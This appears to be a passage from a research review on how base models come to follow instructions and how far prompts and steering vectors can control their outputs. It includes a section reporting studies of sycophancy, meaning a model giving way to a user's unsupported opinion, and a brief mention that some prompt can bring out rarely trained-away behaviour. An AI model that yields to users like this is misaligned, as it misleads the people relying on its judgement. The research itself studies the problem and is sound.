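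The amount of instruction data can be large. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reprints the mid-training mix for OLMo 2, which includes 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions with responses. That is over 20,000 times the size of the LIMA dataset. OLMo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 5.0% of these came from FLAN, 1.1% from the instruction-tuning data of Tülu 3, and about 4.6% from reasoning written by other models, such as QwQ and Gemini. Developers also reuse such data from other models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the OLMo 3 mix almost unchanged.

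The published OLMo 3 base model has already been through this stage. Some of the mathematical ability that Vergara-Browne and colleagues brought out of it with a very short program may therefore have come from data that closely resembles post-training data.

Instruction data in mid-training does not always make a difference after fine-tuning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong pre-trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, varied only the mid-training data, then fine-tuned the models and measured their loss on held-out examples. For the largest model, mid-training on code lowered the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. Mid-training with 5% FLAN instruction data left the loss on LIMA after fine-tuning at 3.316, the same as with web text alone. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on LIMA teaches the response format so quickly that earlier training on instructions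 adds nothing. The models were also small, and the loss after fine-tuning does not show whether the FLAN model was better at answering requests before fine-tuning.

### Qwen2.5 without a template

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answer mathematics questions as if they had already been tuned. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a public collection of competition problems. They first presented the questions without a template, the fixed text around a question that marks it as a user's turn. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each output answered the question, rightly or wrongly, or just continued the text.

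All three Qwen2.5 models answered every question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters, answered least often without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

For two of the Qwen models, they also measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
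|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 69% of the 500 problems in one benchmark when given only the question, but none when given the template. It can hardly have lost its mathematical ability, so the template must have disrupted the form of the output, or perhaps the scorer's ability to read it. The worked examples also lowered its score, although examples were the standard way to get answers from GPT-3.

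Qwen's developers used question-answer pairs from chat data when they pre-trained the Math models. Liu and colleagues' hypothesis is that they joined each question $q$ directly to its answer $o$ and trained on the result as ordinary text. The loss on such a text is

$$-\log p(q,o)=-\log p(q)-\log p(o\mid q)$$

The last term is the instruction-tuning loss. If this hypothesis is right, pre-training already included instruction tuning, on text where the answer directly follows the question with no template. That would explain why adding a template lowers accuracy, because the prompt then no longer looks like that text.

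Nobody outside the company can check this hypothesis, because the training text is not public, and there are other possible explanations. Textbooks and websites also print mathematics problems followed by solutions, and a model trained on a lot of this material might answer problems without a template even if it had seen no chat data. The 500 questions came from the part of MATH intended for training, so the models may have seen these exact problems with their solutions. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the Qwen models also answer requests for letters or recipes without a template. However, the other explanations do not account as easily for why the models do worse with Qwen's own template.

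The result is a reason to be cautious about research that uses Qwen2.5 as an example of an untuned model. Many researchers had tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and most had started from Qwen2.5. Some of the abilities they credited to reinforcement learning may already have been in the base model. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, wrote remarks like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in its solutions before any reinforcement learning.

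### Sycophancy from the first checkpoint to the last

A more direct approach is to follow a model through training and see when its behaviour changes. Huang and Cai (2026) did this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 lines of open models. Of these checkpoints, 504 dated from pre-training. They measured sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no evidence.

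In each trial, the user describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves and run each case with both verdicts. The user then replies, and the model gives a second verdict, which the researchers read from the probabilities of the words "wrong" and "acceptable".

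Capitulation is the extra chance that the model abandons the first verdict when the user states the opposite opinion, compared with a neutral remark. If $r$ is the first verdict and $\text{flip}$ is the probability that the second one differs from it, then

$$S_{\text{op}}=\frac12\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

At the end of OLMo 3 7B's main pre-training stage, the average flip probability was 0.46 after a neutral remark and 0.70 after an opposing opinion, so capitulation was 0.24. Huang and Cai also measured deference. They kept the first verdict the same, switched the user's opinion to the other side, and took half the resulting change in the probability of "wrong". Deference was 0.42 in the published OLMo 3 base model, so switching the user's opinion changed that probability by 84 percentage points on average.

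Yielding to a user is different from following instructions, and a good assistant should do the second without the first. But both require the model to treat the user's line as something that the assistant's next line depends on. A sudden rise in sycophancy may therefore mark the point at which a model starts to treat a text as a conversation. In three of the model lines, capitulation appeared at different stages:

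| Model | When capitulation appears | $S_{\text{op}}$ | Instruction data before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | First 2,000 steps of mid-training | From 0.24 to 0.59 | FLAN and Tülu 3 data, in mid-training |
| Apertus v1 8B | Instruction tuning | From 0.10 to 0.27 | Some instruction-style sources, in pre-training |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Already present at the first checkpoint | No lasting trend over 53 checkpoints | Not analysed by Huang and Cai |

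The OLMo 3 results fit the idea that instruction data produces the behaviour. Deference rose over the same 2,000 steps, but it stayed about the same when the user stated the opinion in the opening message, before the assistant had said anything. This suggests that mid-training mainly changed how the model handled multi-turn conversations. The flip probability after a neutral remark must also have fallen, from 0.46 to 0.41 or less, because otherwise capitulation could not have reached 0.59. The model was therefore keeping to the first verdict a little better when nobody objected, as one would expect if it was getting better at following a conversation.

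Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, is a problem for the simplest version of this idea. Its pre-training text also contained instruction-style sources, yet capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through 15 trillion tokens, with no lasting trend. Perhaps the instruction data was too small a share of the total, came too early, or looked too little like a conversation. K2-Horizon's capitulation was already present at the first published checkpoint, so any rise must have come earlier. MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, a model card for a larger version, describes the family's training data and recipe as public, so researchers could look for the cause there.

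Huang and Cai say they can locate the changes but cannot isolate what caused them. OLMo 3's mid-training added new mathematics, code and reasoning at the same time as the instructions, and the three model lines also differ in size, training length and method. The OLMo 3 rise also appears only when plain "User" and "Assistant" labels mark the turns. With the model's own chat template, the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension test, so no comparison was possible.

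In most of the 30 lines, sycophancy was present before post-training began, which undermines the common view that preference training creates it. Post-training then moved average sycophancy up or down, typically by about 0.11, but had far more influence on which questions a model yields on. For example, Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Hermes 3 share a base model, but in the peanut case, the user's opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's version and from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3.

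Huang and Cai measured this across all 240 cases by trying to predict how strongly each case would affect a finished model from an earlier checkpoint or a related model. They counted only the improvement over predictions based on how the source responds without pressure. For six finished models, using the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, using the best related model from the same base removed up to 44%, and using the model's own checkpoint after DPO removed 85% to 98%. Testing a base model therefore reveals little about where the released assistant will give way to pressure. The main exceptions were OLMo 3 models made by reinforcement learning alone, some of which stayed very close to the base.

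### A model of text from before 1931

If instruction data is the main source of the ability, a model pre-trained without any should be hard to turn into an assistant. One way to get such a model is to train it only on text from before computers existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same architecture on modern web text, using the same amount of computation.

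Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge, even after the researchers removed questions that someone in 1930 could not have answered. Poor scans explain part of the gap. In the researchers' tests, training on raw machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

The untuned model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Given several Python functions, talkie wrote a few correct programs, even though its training texts predate programming languages. These were only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, talkie reversed a function that shifts every letter by five places by changing a plus to a minus. The twin did far better, but its training text included code. In-context learning, at least in this simple form, evidently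 does not depend on web text or instruction data.

To make talkie into an assistant, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on instruction-response pairs built from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Next, they had talkie respond to newly written prompts, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge which responses were better, and trained talkie on these preferences with DPO. During this stage, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

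This shows that a model pre-trained on old text can learn to hold a conversation, but not that old text was enough, because two of the three tuning stages relied on a modern assistant. The rating was only 2.0 when the judge began to influence training, and the same judge that shaped the responses also graded them. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in numbered lists, like a modern web article, so preference training evidently affected its style as well as its willingness to answer.

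Modern text also leaked into the pre-training data. The 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version could give some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks typically come from wrong dates in library records and modern introductions to old books. A model is more likely to learn history from this material than how to act like a chatbot, so leakage is probably the smaller of the two problems. But Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing talkie* that the developers had not released the training text with the model, so outsiders could not check.

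Text from before 1931 is also full of questions with answers and directions for a reader to follow, as in catechisms, school readers and parliamentary debates. A model's training text can therefore include examples of people responding to requests, even if it contains no instruction data in the modern sense.

### Tests of the untuned model

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested talkie before and after tuning. They asked the model whether it knew about a historical event and, if so, what it was and what year it happened. A modern model graded the answers. The untuned model gave the right year and some other correct information for 2.9% of 719 events from before talkie's cutoff, and the tuned model did so for 34.5%. When the year did not have to be right, the figures were 8.8% and 53.3%.

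Most of the difference is probably in the tendency to answer, although the encyclopedias and the conversations with Claude may have added some facts. Luo and colleagues used a single prompt wording with no examples. A prompt with sample exchanges, like URIAL, might have done much better.

Their own model, TypewriterLM, separates old text from modern influence more strictly. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For instruction tuning, they built each response from a historical passage. A program rejected any response containing a word not in the passage, apart from small grammatical words like "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote instructions to match 1,000 of these responses, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

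When the year did not have to be right, TypewriterLM gave correct information about 6.1% of events from before its cutoff, and training on this small dataset raised that to 20.5%. A thousand examples can hardly have taught it about that many of the 576 events, so the information must have come from pre-training. Training on a larger set of 287,860 examples, with instructions written by a tuned copy of TypewriterLM, gave almost the same result, 20.3%.

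A modern model still wrote the instructions in the small dataset and helped select the examples. But Hewitt and colleagues got most of the benefit of instruction tuning by training on responses alone, and the responses in this dataset contain almost no modern language. This makes TypewriterLM better evidence than talkie that ordinary old text can support instruction following.

Its performance was low, however. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons on 376 AlpacaEval requests against GPT-1900, a smaller model of pre-1900 text that had been tuned on responses from modern models. On IFEval, limited to 263 prompts suited to the period, the tuned talkie obeyed 22.6% of the individual rules and GPT-1900 15.4%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got 26.6% from a network with random weights on their version of this test. The scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable,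 but these models clearly have little ability to obey precise rules. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, similarly found that the tuned talkie did better than the untuned one in free writing but struggled with complicated questions.

Luo and colleagues also found that the style of a prompt matters in the way that document inference predicts. They took a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for an everyday scene, and had Claude rewrite the scenes in the prose of the 1800s:

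| Model | Accuracy, modern style | Accuracy, old style |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The modern models lost 7 and 12 points, while the historical ones gained or stayed about the same. An untuned model may therefore seem weak at following requests partly because the requests are written in a style that is rare in its training text.

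Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still describes talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### The source of the ability

A model probably does not need instruction data in pre-training to match responses to requests. The original OLMo did so after training on responses alone, and TypewriterLM did so to a lesser degree after a small amount of tuning. Both had learned mostly from text that people wrote for one another. Instruction data seems to matter more for whether a model answers without any tuning or special prompt. The Qwen2.5 models do, at least in mathematics, while the untuned talkie rarely does. But these models differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show whether instruction data is the cause.

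Most developers have not disclosed what their base models were trained on, and it is hard to infer from a model's behaviour. Apertus shows that training on instruction-style text can have little effect on the behaviour that Huang and Cai measured, so DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text may have contained instructions despite the model's low answering rate. A better test would be to pre-train two models that differ only in whether their data includes instructions, then give both the same requests before and after response tuning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, where they pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Talkie and its twin would be an easier place to start, since both are already trained and public. Their training texts differ in much more than instructions, but if both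 responded to requests equally well after the same light tuning, modern text could not be essential to that ability.

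## Which outputs a prompt can reach, and at what cost to the rest of the text

A model that answers every request may still not give users the text they want. There may be no prompt that produces that text, the user may not find one that does, or the prompt that makes the wanted change may also alter something else. Researchers have studied these problems separately. A suitable prompt seems to exist surprisingly often, at least for very short outputs, but people are bad at finding it and side effects are common.

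### Reachable outputs

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, separates what a system can do from how to make it do it. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues applied its terms to prompts. Suppose that a model has to continue a fixed text $x_0$, and that the user may put up to $k$ extra tokens $u$ in front of it. The reachable set contains every output $y$ that some choice of $u$ produces:

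$$R^k(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{some } u \text{ with } |u|\le k \text{ makes the model continue } u+x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}$$

The model is controllable if, with no limit on $k$, this set contains every sequence of tokens for every fixed text. Nobody can check that directly, so Bhargava and colleagues sampled texts and outputs and measured how many of the outputs were reachable.

Researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages, each 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched by computer for extra tokens that would make the model's top prediction match the token that actually came next. With at most 10 extra tokens, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time for each of the base models Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B.

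The model often already assigns a high probability to the true next token, so other targets are a harder test. For 25 passages, the researchers tried the model's 75 highest-ranked tokens as targets, and at least 85% of these were reachable. When they drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, including the least likely tokens, the figure for Falcon 7B fell to 46%. But among the tokens the search reached, the unlikely ones needed hardly more extra prompt tokens than the likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the model's first choice with four or fewer extra prompt tokens. A low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that no other prompt can produce the token.

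These percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues proved that some results are out of reach for a single layer of self-attention, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. At each position, self-attention computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token available to that position. This average is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and a contribution from the extra tokens. If part of the fixed text's contribution points away from the desired result, the extra tokens have to cancel that part. Each of them can cancel only a limited amount, because the vectors and the network's weights have a limited size. When the misdirected part is larger than $k$ tokens can cancel, no prompt of that length gives the desired result. The limit grows in proportion to $k$, so the theorem rules out fewer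 results for longer prompts. A full network stacks many self-attention layers with other operations in between, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether a prompt can make the network produce a given sentence.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) had already asked the same question about meanings instead of tokens. It treats a meaning as a set of sentences that count as equivalent, and argues that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps only with a small probability. An answer that a prompt produces once in 10,000 attempts is reachable in this sense, but that is of little practical use. The paper also defines a stronger notion, "almost certain reachability", and derives conditions under which a chatbot can reach every meaning in this stronger sense. That result depends on the paper's assumptions about what a well-trained model is, and the experiments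 are limited.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, in a simplified theoretical model of a language model, some prompt can still bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

### From one token to a paragraph

The 97% figure is for single tokens and does not carry over to paragraphs, which are what most users want. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, or roughly $2^{16}$, so there are about $2^{160}$ prompts of up to 10 tokens. That is far more than the $2^{16}$ possible next tokens, so there are enough prompts for each one to have a prompt that produces it. But when a model always picks its most probable token, as in these experiments, each prompt leads to only one continuation. There are about $2^{1600}$ texts of 100 tokens, so prompts of up to 10 tokens can reach at most about one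 in $2^{1440}$ of them.

Nearly all of the other outputs are gibberish, so the count does not show that any particular sensible paragraph is out of reach. It does show that success with one token can't simply be repeated 100 times. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the text it continues, and the same prompt has to work at every step. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work.

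Users rarely need one exact paragraph anyway, since many paragraphs with the right properties would do. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, therefore define reachability by a measured property of the output, such as a formality score from 0 to 1. They divide the scale into $N$ intervals, sample prompts at random, and record which intervals the outputs fall into. If a random prompt has a probability $p$ of reaching some interval, then $m$ prompts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one such interval is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, one needs

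$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

The theorem also requires $m$ to be at least $N$. With 10 intervals, $p$ at 5% and a risk of 5%, 104 prompts are enough. The method works for any model because it uses only the model's outputs.

Cheng and colleagues call a model controllable on a range of values if it can reach those values from every starting prompt. They found that language and image models were "seldom controllable on simple tasks", and that the results depended heavily on the task and the model.

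This result is compatible with the 97% because the experiments count different things. Bhargava and colleagues accepted any string of tokens that worked, including strings that mean nothing to a person. In the *GenCtrl* procedure, an output that only one prompt in a million produces will almost certainly count as unreachable. The *GenCtrl* standard is closer to what an ordinary user can reach by trying a few sensible prompts before giving up.

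### Whether users find the prompt

When a user fails to get a certain output, the model may be unable to produce it, or the user may be unable to steer the model there. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let $r$ measure how much a user values an output. The user's loss, compared with the best output imaginable, is then a sum of two gaps:

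$$r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{user}}=\underbrace{(r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{model}})}_{\text{producibility gap}}+\underbrace{(r_{\text{model}}-r_{\text{user}})}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

$r_{\text{model}}$ is the value of the best output the model can produce, and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the value of the output the user gets. If the best imaginable picture is worth 10 to the user, the model's best is worth 9, and the user gets one worth 5, then the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4.

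Measuring the steerability gap is normally difficult because it requires knowing what a user wants and what the model could have produced. Vafa and colleagues have the model produce an output, show it to a person, and ask that person to reproduce it with the same model, so they know the goal and know that the model can reach it.

Their main study covered ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images, with five attempts at each. Other people rated the results and said they would be dissatisfied with the reproduction in 60% of cases and very satisfied in only 10%. Practice helped little, as the fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress.

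Even some of this progress came from having more attempts. Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any generated image, then compared the best image from these blind rewrites with the best from the user's own attempts. With the same number of attempts, the blind rewrites achieved 52% of the users' improvement, and with 20 rewrites they achieved 87%.

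The users may have described the images badly, or the models may have rendered good descriptions badly. To find out, the researchers asked raters whether a user's first prompt better described the goal image or the image the model made from that prompt. The raters chose the goal 54% of the time. If the models had followed the prompts closely, the raters should usually have chosen the generated image. But a vague prompt could fit both images equally well and also lead to a figure near 50%, so the test doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the models.

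A smaller study applied the same design to text. Five language models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style. Sixty-two people then saw an original headline and its rewritten version, and tried to prompt the model to turn the original into the rewrite. To prevent them from dictating the answer, the study barred words that appeared only in the rewritten version. Raters were very satisfied with 18% of the results. They judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, with a standard error of 3 points, so the users made no measurable progress.

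The ban on words makes this task harder than ordinary use, where users can ask for the word they want. Most users also have a looser goal than an exact headline. The low satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence about everyday prompting than the lack of improvement. These users saw the goal and the result side by side five times, and their corrections still didn't bring the result closer to the goal.

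### Suggested directions

Vafa and colleagues also tested a way to steer image models without repeated prompting. After an initial prompt, the user chooses at each step between the current image and two variations of it. This is easier because the user only has to recognise the desired image, not describe it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to decide how different the variations should be at each step, with simulated users who always choose the image closest to the goal.

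The experiment had 500 participants and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and fairly small model. The goal images were either ordinary pictures or geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

| Method | Average gain in similarity, pictures | Last image better than first, pictures | Average gain in similarity, tiles | Last image better than first, tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
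| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing among trained variations | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The trained suggestions more than doubled the average gain. Vafa and colleagues trained them on the same computed measure of similarity that they used to score the results, which may favour the trained suggestions somewhat. Random variations had no such advantage and still beat rewriting the prompt. The researchers did not build a version for text, where readers can't compare two long passages at a glance as they can two pictures.

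It is easy to make a model more steerable by making it less useful. A model with only one possible output, for example, is perfectly steerable. Restricting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to a few random starting points brought users closer to their goals but made the model worse at matching images from other sources.

### Miscalibration and side effects

A single rating of closeness does not show how an output misses its goal. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas compute each property, so no judge model is involved. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on the length of words and sentences, and formality on the mix of parts of speech. The researchers scale each property from 0 to 1 and treat the four values as a text's coordinates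 in space. A request is then a movement from one point to another.

Let $z_0$ be the source text, $z^*$ the requested result and $\hat z$ the actual result. The steering error is the distance between $\hat z$ and $z^*$. One can split the error $z^*-\hat z$ into a part $e_{\parallel}$ along the requested direction and a part $e_{\perp}$ at right angles to it. Then

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\|e_{\parallel}\|}{\|z^*-z_0\|},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\|e_{\perp}\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}$$

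Miscalibration is how far the text overshoots or undershoots the requested movement, as a share of that movement. Orthogonality, Chang and colleagues' measure of side effects, is the share of the actual movement that is at right angles to the requested movement.

Suppose that a user asks for a text that is harder to read but no longer than before:

| | Reading difficulty | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 0.3 | 0.5 |
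| Requested result | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Actual result | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Reading difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Length rose by 0.4, and the text moved a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$, so the side effects are 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.4^2}$, about 0.41, and nearly all of it comes from length. The result would have looked fairly good if only reading difficulty had been measured.

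Chang and colleagues tested 2,048 requests on 64 texts from news articles, Reddit, novels and screen synopses. Each request asked for changes to three of the four properties. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the researchers grouped the scores into the same steps so that the vagueness of these words would not count against a model.

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest and newest Llama model in the test, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved, and the best median in the Llama family was 0.718, again for Llama 3.3 70B. This measure is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement, so 0.718 corresponds to about 46 degrees, at which a rewrite moves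 slightly further sideways than in the requested direction. The GPT, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models showed the same pattern, as did OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini.

The term "side effects" is a little too strong for this test. When a user requests three changes, the test can count a model as having side effects just because it made those changes in the wrong proportions, such as making the text much harder and slightly longer when the user wanted it slightly harder and much longer. The clearest evidence of side effects comes from requests to change reading difficulty that don't mention formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made these texts harder to read, it also tended to make them more formal.

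Reading difficulty and formality usually go together in real text, so document inference would predict this side effect. It would also predict that requests that go against the correlation are harder to meet, and they were. The median steering error was 0.404 when both properties had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions, as in a text that is harder to read but less formal. All the models tested had gone through post-training, so the correlation survives it. The experiment can't show whether post-training weakened the correlation, because it included no base models.

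### Attempts to reduce side effects

More detailed prompts mostly improved calibration. Chang and colleagues tried adding specific editing instructions, asking the model to explain its edits first, and telling it not to change anything else. The best combination lowered the median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every kind of prompt.

Best-of-N sampling has the model write $N$ rewrites and keeps the one with the smallest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1 with one attempt (0.429), and its median side effects fell to 0.673. The small model can therefore produce good rewrites but rarely does, much as a base model rarely produces good answers. Progress was slow after that. Each doubling of $N$ lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so the five doublings from 4 to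 128 attempts lowered it by at most 0.155. The method also needs a way to score every attempt, and formulas can score length or reading difficulty but not most of what users want.

Reinforcement learning can make the rare rewrites more common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the steering error as a penalty, on a simpler task with just two properties, reading difficulty and formality, and a request to change one of them. These are averages on new texts:

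| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training reduced the steering error by 60%, and a single attempt now beat the best of 128. But all of the improvement was in calibration, and side effects rose slightly. (They are much lower than the earlier medians because the task is simpler and these are means.)

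The comparison slightly favours the untrained model, because before training Llama returned the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which produces no side effects but also no progress. After training it stopped doing this. Training that penalised only the side effects reduced them to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than the 1.0 a model would get by leaving every text unchanged.

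Chang and colleagues also report that the trained model handles the two properties more independently. Before training, average side effects were 0.114 higher for requests that went against the usual correlation than for requests that followed it, and afterwards the difference was only 0.005. This is less impressive because the gap closed mainly through an increase in side effects, from 0.216 to 0.322, for requests that followed the correlation. Side effects for requests that went against it barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

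The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, and the researchers applied reinforcement learning to only one small model. Larger models might gain more from it, but a reward that covers many properties may be harder to learn from than one that covers two.

### Uneven steering of personas

Some users want to change a model's persona, a character with its own traits and habits that the model can simulate, rather than the style of a text. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tested how far prompts can shift 32 such traits, including agreeableness and political liberalism, in six tuned models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

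The prompt began with one or more statements given as principles for the model, such as "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations and arguments with others". The model was then asked whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and its yes and no answers were counted. The steerability index is how far the answers move towards one extreme, divided by the distance between the two extremes. An index of 0 means that the prompt had no effect, and a negative value means that it moved the answers away from that extreme.

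The results varied across models, traits and directions. A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. For IBM's Granite 7B, the figures were 0.05 and 0.16. Llama 3 8B moved 0.42 towards the ethical and philosophical positions in the test, but only 0.17 towards the political ones. More statements usually had a stronger effect, and the more capable models needed fewer.

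Part of the difference between directions comes from where the models start. If a model already gives the agreeable answer 90% of the time, its index can't rise much above 0.1 in that direction, but it could reach 0.9 in the other. Miehling and colleagues found that many models start far from the middle, and that starting points differ between models. They think training that moves a model towards one set of preferences also limits which other personas a prompt can produce. Their test uses yes-or-no answers, which may not match how a model behaves in a longer conversation.

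### Steering vectors

A developer with access to a model's internals can also steer it without a prompt. A steering vector is a list of numbers that one adds to the model's hidden states while it writes. The simplest kind comes from two sets of example texts, one with the desired property and one with its opposite. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states that the two sets produce at some layer, then

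$$s=\text{mean}(h^+)-\text{mean}(h^-),\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+\lambda s$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes towards the opposite property. No weights change, so the developer can switch the vector on and off.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) compared this method with prompting on summaries of chats, news and scientific papers. It tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and each vector was made from 100 pairs of texts. In small models, the vectors had the stronger effect. For example, on a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. With a neutral prompt and a vector, it was 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In large models, prompts and vectors worked about equally well.

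The vectors had few side effects of the kind that Chang and colleagues measured. A vector for toxicity also made the summaries more negative, but the others generally did not change the measured properties they weren't targeting. However, Braun and colleagues did not measure formality, so their test would have missed the strongest link between properties in the rewriting experiments.

Steering vectors reduce the quality of the text. At high strengths, the models invented facts to fit the desired tone, such as happy events that the article did not mention. At even higher strengths, they repeated the same few words. Larger models could be steered more strongly before this happened. Prompts had almost no effect on quality.

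Combining a prompt with a steering vector of moderate strength gave the best balance between steering effect and text quality. For Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 plus a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 alone. Braun and colleagues also tried adding the vector only at tokens where the hidden state did not yet show enough of the property, which reduced the damage to the text but weakened the effect. This method is a simple form of feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that reliable control requires feedback because no training can anticipate every situation in which a model will run.

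How specific the goal is also matters. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, a response might have to express autonomy. At the next, it has to do so in a certain way, by presenting decisions as the speaker's own. At the most specific, it has to contain the word "self-authored". A judge model scored each response from 0 to 4 for the goal, for following the user's question and for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for personality goals with Gemma 2 9B:

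| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
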